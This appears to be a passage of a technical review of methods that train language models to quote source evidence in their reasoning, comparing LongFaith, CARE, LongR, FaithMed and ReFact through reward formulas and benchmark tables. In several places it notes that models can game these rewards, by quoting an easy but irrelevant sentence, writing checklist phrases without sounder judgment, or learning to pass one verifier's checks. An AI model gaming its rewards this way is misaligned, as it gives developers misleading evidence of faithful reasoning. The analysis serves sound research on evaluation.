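Prompting can get a model to quote its sources, but the model may quote too little, choose the wrong passage or fail to follow the instruction. Training can make quoting a normal part of the model's reasoning. Most of the systems here start with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to reproduce example traces, and then use reinforcement learning to improve on them.

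Rewarding only correct answers can lower the share of supported steps, and it did not detectably improve how three search agents chose their citations. Researchers have therefore added rewards for the evidence itself, which range from checking that a quotation exists to testing whether the quotations are enough to answer the question.

### Learning from cited examples

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *LONGFAITH*, trained a model on examples alone. To make each example, they gave a language model a question from MuSiQue with its annotated supporting facts and correct answer, and asked it to reason step by step with citation markers such as "[1]". The model being trained then learned to reproduce that reasoning when given the same question with all 20 documents.

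They also built preference pairs, which teach a model to favor one trace over another. The preferred trace was always the cited one. The rejected trace had one of three faults: its writer hadn't seen the correct answer and supporting facts, it had no citations, or its writer had worked from memory without the documents.

The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B's final answer exactly matched the correct one after training on 2,000 examples or pairs:

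| Training | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but prompted to cite | 19.0% | 39.2% | 30.4% |
| Examples without citations | 40.2% | 51.8% | 52.0% |
| Examples with citations | 40.6% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Preference pairs | 46.6% | 59.0% | 58.6% |

The second and third rows come closest to isolating the effect of the citations, since the writer had the same facts and answers both times. Scores were 0.4 to 3.6 points higher with citations. Each test had 500 questions, so chance could explain much of the difference.

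The far larger gain over the untrained model comes partly from a change in answer format. In a related test on MuSiQue, training on cited examples raised the F1 score of the final answer from 25.8 to 56.8. But when the researchers looked for the correct answer anywhere in the response, the score fell from 64.2% to 62.8%. This suggests that much of what the model learned was to finish with a short, clean answer. The second measure is also imperfect, because a response can mention the right answer but end with a different one.

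LongFaith's markers show which document to check, but a reasoning trace can contain "[1]" without repeating anything from document 1. CARE, published seven months later, trains the model to copy the source text into its reasoning.

### Rewarding quotations that exist

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Context Fidelity via Native Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, made CARE's training examples from HotpotQA in three stages:

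1. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned about a question from its documents. The researchers kept the trace only if the answer was correct.
2. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the trace to include the annotated supporting facts. The researchers kept it only if all the facts were there.
3. A pair of markers went around each fact, to show where the copied text began and ended.

This produced 7,739 examples. The evidence was added after the reasoning was written, much as in post-hoc citation, but the model is trained only on the finished version, with each fact in place.

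Reinforcement learning then used questions without annotated facts. The reward was

reward = 0.7 × answer + 0.1 × format + 0.2 × retrieval

The answer part is the F1 score between the model's answer and the correct one. The model receives the retrieval part if it uses the markers and everything inside them appears in the context.

CARE improved all three models tested. The first pair of columns gives the average F1 on four sets of questions from LongBench, a benchmark of long documents. The second pair covers CofCA, whose Wikipedia passages contain altered facts.

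| Model | LongBench, before | LongBench, after | CofCA, before | CofCA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5 | 59.8 | 48.1 | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.8 | 56.8 | 58.4 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.6 | 61.6 | 64.4 | 67.8 |

The retrieval reward accounts for only a small part of this improvement. Averaged over all five sets, Qwen2.5-7B scored 48.3 before training and 48.8 after training on the examples. Reinforcement learning without the retrieval reward raised the score to 54.4, and adding the reward raised it to 56.2. Moving gradually from easier to harder training questions raised it to 58.4.

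The reward is also easy to satisfy. On the Varn Bridge question, a model could copy a sentence about the ferry terminal from Document 3 and receive the full retrieval reward. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint is loose, but it works on any question with a known answer, even if no one has marked the evidence.

CARE's gains didn't carry over to the newer Qwen3 models. When Jin and colleagues applied it to them, average F1 on five LongBench sets went from 53.0 to 52.3 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 56.0 to 56.2 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Qwen3 models write long reasoning traces, which Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 don't do by default. Some of CARE's original gain may therefore have come from teaching models to reason at length.

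### Rewarding informative quotations

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, measure how much the question and document help a second model to predict each quotation. For a quotation s,

reward(s) = 1 − L(s | question, document) / L(s)

L is the average negative log-probability of the quotation's tokens, so a high value means the text is hard to predict. The second model, Qwen3-4B, doesn't change during training. If L is 5 without the document and 0.5 with it, the quotation scores 0.9. In one of the paper's examples, a common-sense sentence scored 0.38 and a sentence containing a random identifier scored 0.91.

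A trace's quotation reward is the average score of its quotations, or zero if it has none. A correct answer adds 2 points and a valid format adds 1. With a valid format, a wrong answer can earn at most 2 points even with excellent quotations, while a correct answer without quotations earns 3.

Dividing by L(s) raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on LongBench v2, a harder benchmark of long documents, from 32.4% to 36.2%. Training with rewards for the answer and format alone gave 32.8%. Yu and colleagues explain that the undivided reward encourages the model to quote long or obscure passages, which are hard to predict without the document.

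A further control separates the reward from the instruction to quote:

| Qwen3-8B, trained with | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|
| Answer and format rewards, no request to quote | 32.8% |
| Answer and format rewards, request to quote | 31.8% |
| The same request, plus the quotation reward | 36.2% |

Asking for quotations didn't help on its own, so the gain came from rewarding them. This is better evidence for a quotation reward than CARE's comparison, because the prompts were identical. The model also learned to quote during reinforcement learning, without needing example traces that contained quotations. Its first training stage used general instruction data.

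Irrelevant quotations can still receive a positive reward, because a document makes its own sentences easier to predict. The researchers compared relevant evidence with irrelevant names, numbers and facts. The relevant evidence always scored higher, by 0.25 to 0.40 on average. Because the reward is an average, adding a weaker quotation to a strong one lowers it.

LongR scores each quotation separately and doesn't check whether the quotations are sufficient together. "Ada Holm was born in August 1889" would get the same score whether or not the model also quoted the bridge's opening date.

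*Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) treats evidence as a set that the model builds up. It gives separate rewards for adding, dropping and linking evidence, with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and a reward for the answer with a weight of 1.0. It measures sufficiency as the share of annotated evidence that the model keeps, so this measure works only on questions whose evidence has been annotated.

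### Scoring each step

Rewards for quotations barely measure whether the model draws the right conclusion from them. FaithMed, the medical system from Zhang and colleagues, uses a checklist that clinicians helped design. The checklist follows five stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, finding evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the decision.

The researchers started with 26 criteria and tried them on 300 reasoning traces. They merged criteria that produced nearly the same results, dropped those that almost every trace passed or failed, and rewrote those that rarely applied. A medical expert edited the 15 that remained.

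Two of the criteria resemble the step-level check described earlier. One requires every cited claim to match its passage, keep the direction of any relationship the passage describes, and need no unstated inference. The other requires the model to report when its search results don't address what it was searching for.

At each step, a judge model applies only the relevant criteria. A step that issues a search, for example, isn't judged on the final decision. Training then compares the step with others that the model took after seeing similar evidence. For step k of trace i,

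advantage(i, k) = answer advantage(i) + 0.05 × step advantage(i, k)

An *advantage* is how much better something scored than the alternatives. Training makes steps with a positive advantage more likely and steps with a negative one less likely.

The table gives average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks. The last two columns are for models that first learned from example traces by DeepSeek-R1.

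| Reward | 1.7B | 4B | 1.7B, examples first | 4B, examples first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 38.6% | 52.5% | 41.0% | 54.2% |
| Answer only | 41.0% | 56.5% | 46.0% | 57.4% |
| Answer and checklist, whole trace | 41.5% | 56.8% | 43.8% | 57.1% |
| Answer and checklist, each step | 47.8% | 61.2% | 47.1% | 59.5% |

(The paper's introduction puts the gain over answer-only rewards at 10.8%, but the first two columns average 5.8 points, as its abstract says.)

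Giving the whole trace one checklist score barely helped, and it lowered accuracy for the models that had first been trained on examples. This is probably because a single score rewards or penalizes an early search for how the model appraised the evidence later.

Step-level scores gave the best results in every column, but their lead over answer-only rewards fell to 1.1 and 2.1 points when the model was first trained on examples. A developer who already has good example traces should expect the smaller gain from step-level scores.

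The traces also scored higher on the checklist, with the 4-billion-parameter model's score for appraising evidence rising from 26.1 to 48.5. This gain is weaker evidence of sound reasoning because training rewarded the same criteria. Many of them test for explicit statements, so a model can learn to write "this passage applies to the patient" without getting better at judging whether it does.

### How ReFact makes its examples

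ReFact, by Jin and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to train a model to restate evidence as it reasons, because its reward depends partly on whether the quotations are sufficient for the answer. The researchers took questions, passages and annotated supporting facts from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. A stronger teacher model, Gemini 3.1, wrote the example reasoning traces.

The teacher's prompt required a quotation before every claim that the supporting facts could back. Each quotation went inside a numbered pair of evidence tags and had to be verbatim, but it could be a name, a phrase, a sentence or part of a paragraph. After each quotation, the teacher had to continue the sentence with words such as "which tells me" and say what followed from the evidence.

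With quotation marks in place of the tags, a trace in this style might read:

> I need the opening date and the designer. "The Varn Bridge, designed by Ada Holm, opened in May 1931" (evidence 1) gives both. "Ada Holm was born in August 1889" (evidence 2), so her 1931 birthday was still three months away when the bridge opened, and she was 41.

The numbers give only the order of the quotations, so a reader or a program has to search the context for the quoted words to find which document they came from.

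Jin and colleagues call the method adaptive because the model is meant to decide when to quote and how much. The teacher's choices were more limited, because it was instructed to quote whenever a supporting fact was available, and people had already picked out those facts. The student has the harder job of finding them in the documents.

A trace became a training example only if it passed four filters:

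- **Format:** the reasoning, answer and evidence tags are in the right form.
- **Accuracy:** the answer is correct.
- **Traceability:** all the quoted text appears in the annotated supporting facts.
- **Answerability:** a second model, GPT-4o, can reach the correct answer from the quotations alone.

The last filter applies a version of the quotation test to a whole answer, with the same risk that the second model already knows the answer. Models can answer many HotpotQA questions from memory, but the paper reports no control without quotations. It also prints the same prompt for the verifier as for generating traces, so it isn't clear whether GPT-4o could reply that the quotations weren't enough.

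The researchers then hid each question's passages among unrelated novels and journal articles, bringing the input to 32,000, 64,000 or 128,000 tokens. The student had to reproduce the teacher's short trace from this longer input.

### How ReFact scores a trace

After learning from the examples, the student practised with reinforcement learning. The four filters became parts of the reward:

reward = 0.1 × format + 0.5 × accuracy + 0.1 × traceability + 0.3 × answerability

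For each question, the student generates four traces. The training method, a form of *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), calculates each trace's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the trace's reward.

Suppose that each part scores 0 or 1 and the student writes these four traces about the Varn Bridge:

| Trace | Parts earned | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes both sentences and answers 41 | All four | 1.0 | +0.3 |
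| Quotes only Holm's birth date and answers 41 | Format, accuracy, traceability | 0.7 | 0 |
| Quotes only an invented sentence, "Holm was young in 1931", and answers 41 | Format, accuracy | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Quotes both sentences and answers 42 | Format, traceability, answerability | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The average is 0.7. Training makes the first trace more likely and the last two less likely, and the second has no effect. An answer-only reward would have scored the first three equally.

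The second trace's advantage depends on the other traces in the group. If the first trace had also left out the opening date, the average would have been 0.625 and both incomplete traces would have had an advantage of +0.075. Training would then have encouraged insufficient quotations because the student had produced no better trace in that group. The example traces reduce this risk by teaching the student to write some complete traces before reinforcement learning starts.

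Many versions of GRPO, including the one in CARE, also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. ReFact doesn't, so a group of traces with nearly equal rewards has little effect on the model.

### Accuracy and length

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B and compared them with the untrained models and three other training methods. One of these, LongAlign, trains on general long-document instructions. The table shows average answer F1 on five question sets from the first version of LongBench, followed by the average trace length in tokens.

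| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 53.0 / 969 | 56.0 / 1,177 |
| LongAlign | 50.6 / 1,114 | 56.1 / 1,154 |
| LongFaith | 51.2 / 441 | 53.5 / 646 |
| CARE | 52.3 / 1,641 | 56.2 / 1,204 |
| ReFact | 55.3 / 401 | 58.4 / 677 |

ReFact raised the average by 2.3 and 2.4 points and shortened the traces by 59% and 42%. (The untrained 8-billion-parameter model's MuSiQue score is 49.7 in one of the paper's tables and 47.6 in another. The average of 56.0 fits the lower figure. With the higher one, the gain would be 2.0 points.)

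The reward has no length term, so the short traces probably come from imitating the teacher. LongFaith also trains on examples written by a model that was given the supporting facts, and its traces are short too.

On LV-Eval, which repeats its questions with contexts of different lengths, the average score rose from 37.7 to 41.9 for the smaller model and from 44.4 to 49.1 for the larger one. The benefit shrank as the context grew. Across the four sets of questions, the larger model gained about 7 points with 16,000 tokens of context and 3 points with 128,000.

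ReFact did not improve accuracy on LongBench v2. The smaller model went from 27.7% to 27.6% and the larger one from 35.9% to 35.4%. ReFact did save computation by shortening the reasoning traces, from 3,045 to 944 tokens for the smaller model and from 3,135 to 1,796 for the larger one.

LongR raised scores on LongBench v2, but its results are not comparable with ReFact's because differences in test conditions changed scores about as much as training did. Without extra training, the official Qwen3-8B scored 35.9% in the ReFact study and 33.0% in the LongR study. Qwen3-4B scored lower in the ReFact study, at 27.7% compared with 31.5%.

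### Fewer quotations, closer to the evidence

The researchers also compared the restated facts with the annotated supporting facts on the first version of LongBench. The table shows the F1 for that match, followed by the average number of facts restated in each trace:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 36.4 / 25 | 41.2 / 22 |
| CARE | 44.0 / 32 | 45.1 / 25 |
| ReFact | 45.2 / 9 | 51.0 / 7 |

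ReFact restated about a third as many facts as the untrained models and matched the annotations better. This agrees with *Copy Less, Ground More*, which found that copying relevant text is more useful than copying a lot of it. The exact counts are harder to interpret, because the ReFact paper doesn't explain how facts were counted in traces without evidence tags.

On the smaller model, CARE scores only 1.2 points of F1 below ReFact, despite restating far fewer facts. Both methods trained the model on annotated facts, but only ReFact also used them in its reward, so its model got more training in matching annotators' choices.

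### Following documents that contradict memory

The next table covers ConFiQA, whose passages contain false facts. Each cell gives the share of answers that exactly match what the passages say (higher is better), then the memorised override (lower is better).

| Model | Questions | No extra training | CARE | ReFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | One fact, false | 51.9 / 17.1 | 67.2 / 12.8 | 69.0 / 11.6 |
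| Qwen3-4B | Several facts, one false | 56.6 / 20.7 | 63.1 / 18.3 | 64.5 / 16.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Several facts, all false | 54.4 / 15.7 | 58.4 / 13.9 | 59.2 / 11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | One fact, false | 48.4 / 20.8 | 67.4 / 14.6 | 65.6 / 13.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Several facts, one false | 54.5 / 22.3 | 65.1 / 19.4 | 64.2 / 18.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Several facts, all false | 55.5 / 15.8 | 60.4 / 12.8 | 61.9 / 11.7 |

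ReFact had the lowest override in all six rows. It also raised source preference, the other measure of following the passages, by 3 to 5 points over the untrained models. But CARE had already achieved most of the gain in exact matches, and it had more exact matches than ReFact in two of the larger model's three sets. Even after ReFact training, the models gave the memorised answer 12% to 18% of the time.

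The researchers also found that layers that earlier work had linked to recalling memorised facts were less active after training. This fits the other results, but it doesn't show that the restated facts caused the change. The models could have learned to attend more to the documents in general.

### What each reward adds

The researchers trained versions of ReFact with parts of the method missing. These are the average F1 scores:

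| Training | LongBench, 4B | LongBench, 8B | LV-Eval, 4B | LV-Eval, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 56.0 | 37.7 | 44.4 |
| Examples of answers only | 52.2 | 56.3 | 36.8 | 42.6 |
| Examples with traces | 54.1 | 57.0 | 39.3 | 47.3 |
| Then rewards for format and accuracy | 54.8 | 57.5 | 39.8 | 48.1 |
| Plus traceability | 54.4 | 56.5 | 40.9 | 47.3 |
| Plus answerability | 55.3 | 58.4 | 41.9 | 49.1 |

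Adding the traceability reward lowered the average in three of the four columns. Adding answerability then raised it in all four, by 0.9 to 1.9 points. This makes sense because a model can earn the traceability reward with a short, accurate quotation that does little to answer the question. For example, "Opened in May 1931" is traceable but isn't enough to work out Holm's age.

Adding the two rewards to reinforcement learning that rewarded only format and accuracy raised scores by 0.5 to 2.1 points. The smallest gains could easily be due to chance, since each LongBench set has at most 200 questions. But scores rose in all four columns, which is more convincing than any single gain.

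The researchers didn't test the answerability reward without the traceability reward, so it isn't clear whether rewarding traceability helps. It may still be worth doing, because otherwise a model could invent a convenient quotation and pass the answerability test. A developer could instead make traceability a condition for earning the answerability reward, so that an invented quotation would earn neither reward.

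Another test removed the numbers from the evidence tags in the training examples. Average F1 on LongBench fell by 1.2 points for the smaller model and 0.9 for the larger one. The models also wrote more quotations. The average number of tag pairs per question set rose from 659 to 1,008 for the smaller model and from 482 to 687 for the larger one. Perhaps numbering the quotations in order helps a model keep track of what it has already quoted.

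### The missing comparisons

Jin and colleagues didn't test ReFact against a system that adds citations after the answer, though they present it as an improvement on that approach. Of their four baselines, LongFaith and CARE put evidence in the reasoning trace, and the other two don't add citations. The study therefore doesn't show how ReFact compares with writing an answer first and then finding sources for it.

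It also doesn't isolate the effect of restating facts, because removing the tag numbers leaves the quotations in place and training on answers alone removes the whole trace. A fair control would have the same teacher write equally short traces from the same supporting facts, without quoting them. LongFaith's comparison is the closest to this, and in it the citations added at most 3.6 points.

Without that control, the teacher could plausibly explain much of the gain. Gemini 3.1 is far more capable than either student, and it was given the relevant facts when it wrote each trace. The students may have benefited mainly from training on direct, well-organised reasoning. A developer who copies the method could run the missing control with fairly little extra compute, because it needs only a second set of teacher traces and the first stage of training.

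ReFact's traceability reward compares quotations with the annotated supporting facts, whereas CARE compares them with the whole context, so ReFact's reward gives no credit for an accurate and relevant quotation if the annotators didn't mark that sentence. The method also needs annotations for every training question, which most organisations don't have for their own documents. Checking quotations against the whole context would remove that need, and the answerability reward would still discourage irrelevant quotations.

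More surprisingly, the study doesn't report how often the finished models' quotations are sufficient. It uses answerability to filter examples and reward traces, but its test results measure overlap with the annotated facts. Two of its other measures don't fill the gap:

- The correct answer was easier to predict from ReFact's traces than from other methods' traces. A trace that states the correct answer makes it easy to predict, whatever evidence it contains.
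- GPT-5.4 gave ReFact's traces higher marks for qualities such as factuality and completeness. Its instructions described the ideal trace as "MINIMAL AND SUFFICIENT" and told it to mark down irrelevant facts, which favors a method that writes short traces.

A developer could fill this gap by running the quotation test on the finished models' traces. The verifier should come from a developer other than OpenAI, because the models may have learned to pass GPT-4o's checks in particular.

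All these results come from models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. Larger models already copy text accurately, as the tests on clinical guidelines showed, so they may have less to gain from learning the format. They still often quote too little to support a claim. A sufficiency reward might help, but the study doesn't test this.

### Deptford Creek or the River Thames?

The paper's case study is meant to show ReFact avoiding a mistake. The question is which body of water is near George Mills's birthplace, and the reference answer is the River Thames. According to one passage, Mills, a footballer, was born in Deptford. Another passage is about Deptford, a district of London.

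The untrained model found both passages and wrote in its trace that Deptford is on the south bank of the Thames and that Deptford Creek flows into the river. After some hesitation, it answered "Deptford Creek", in a trace of 1,721 tokens. The ReFact model quoted Mills's birthplace, then "Deptford is an area on the south bank of the River Thames", and answered "River Thames", in a trace of 1,273 tokens.

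Jin and colleagues conclude that the untrained model explored too much and abandoned a supported answer. But "Deptford Creek" is also a reasonable answer, because the question asks for a body of water near Deptford and the untrained model found the creek in the passage's section on Deptford's geography. The dataset accepts only one answer, so the scoring marks "Deptford Creek" as wrong.

The ReFact trace has a weak step of its own. It quotes a sentence about another river, the Ravensbourne, which separates Deptford from Greenwich. It then prefers the Thames as the "most relevant and prominent" body of water. The question doesn't ask for the most prominent one, and none of the quotations says which is nearest. A strict step-level check would fail this inference even though the final answer matches the reference. (The quotations are numbered 1, 2 and 4, so either the model skipped a number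 or the figure leaves one out.)

The trace would still probably earn ReFact's answerability reward. Its quotations include Mills's birthplace and its location beside the Thames but not the creek, so a second model that sees only those quotations has little reason to think of the creek. The test can detect missing evidence for the trace's answer, but not missing evidence for a different answer. If the second model also saw the rest of the passage about Deptford, it would have both candidates and might reply that the question has no single answer.
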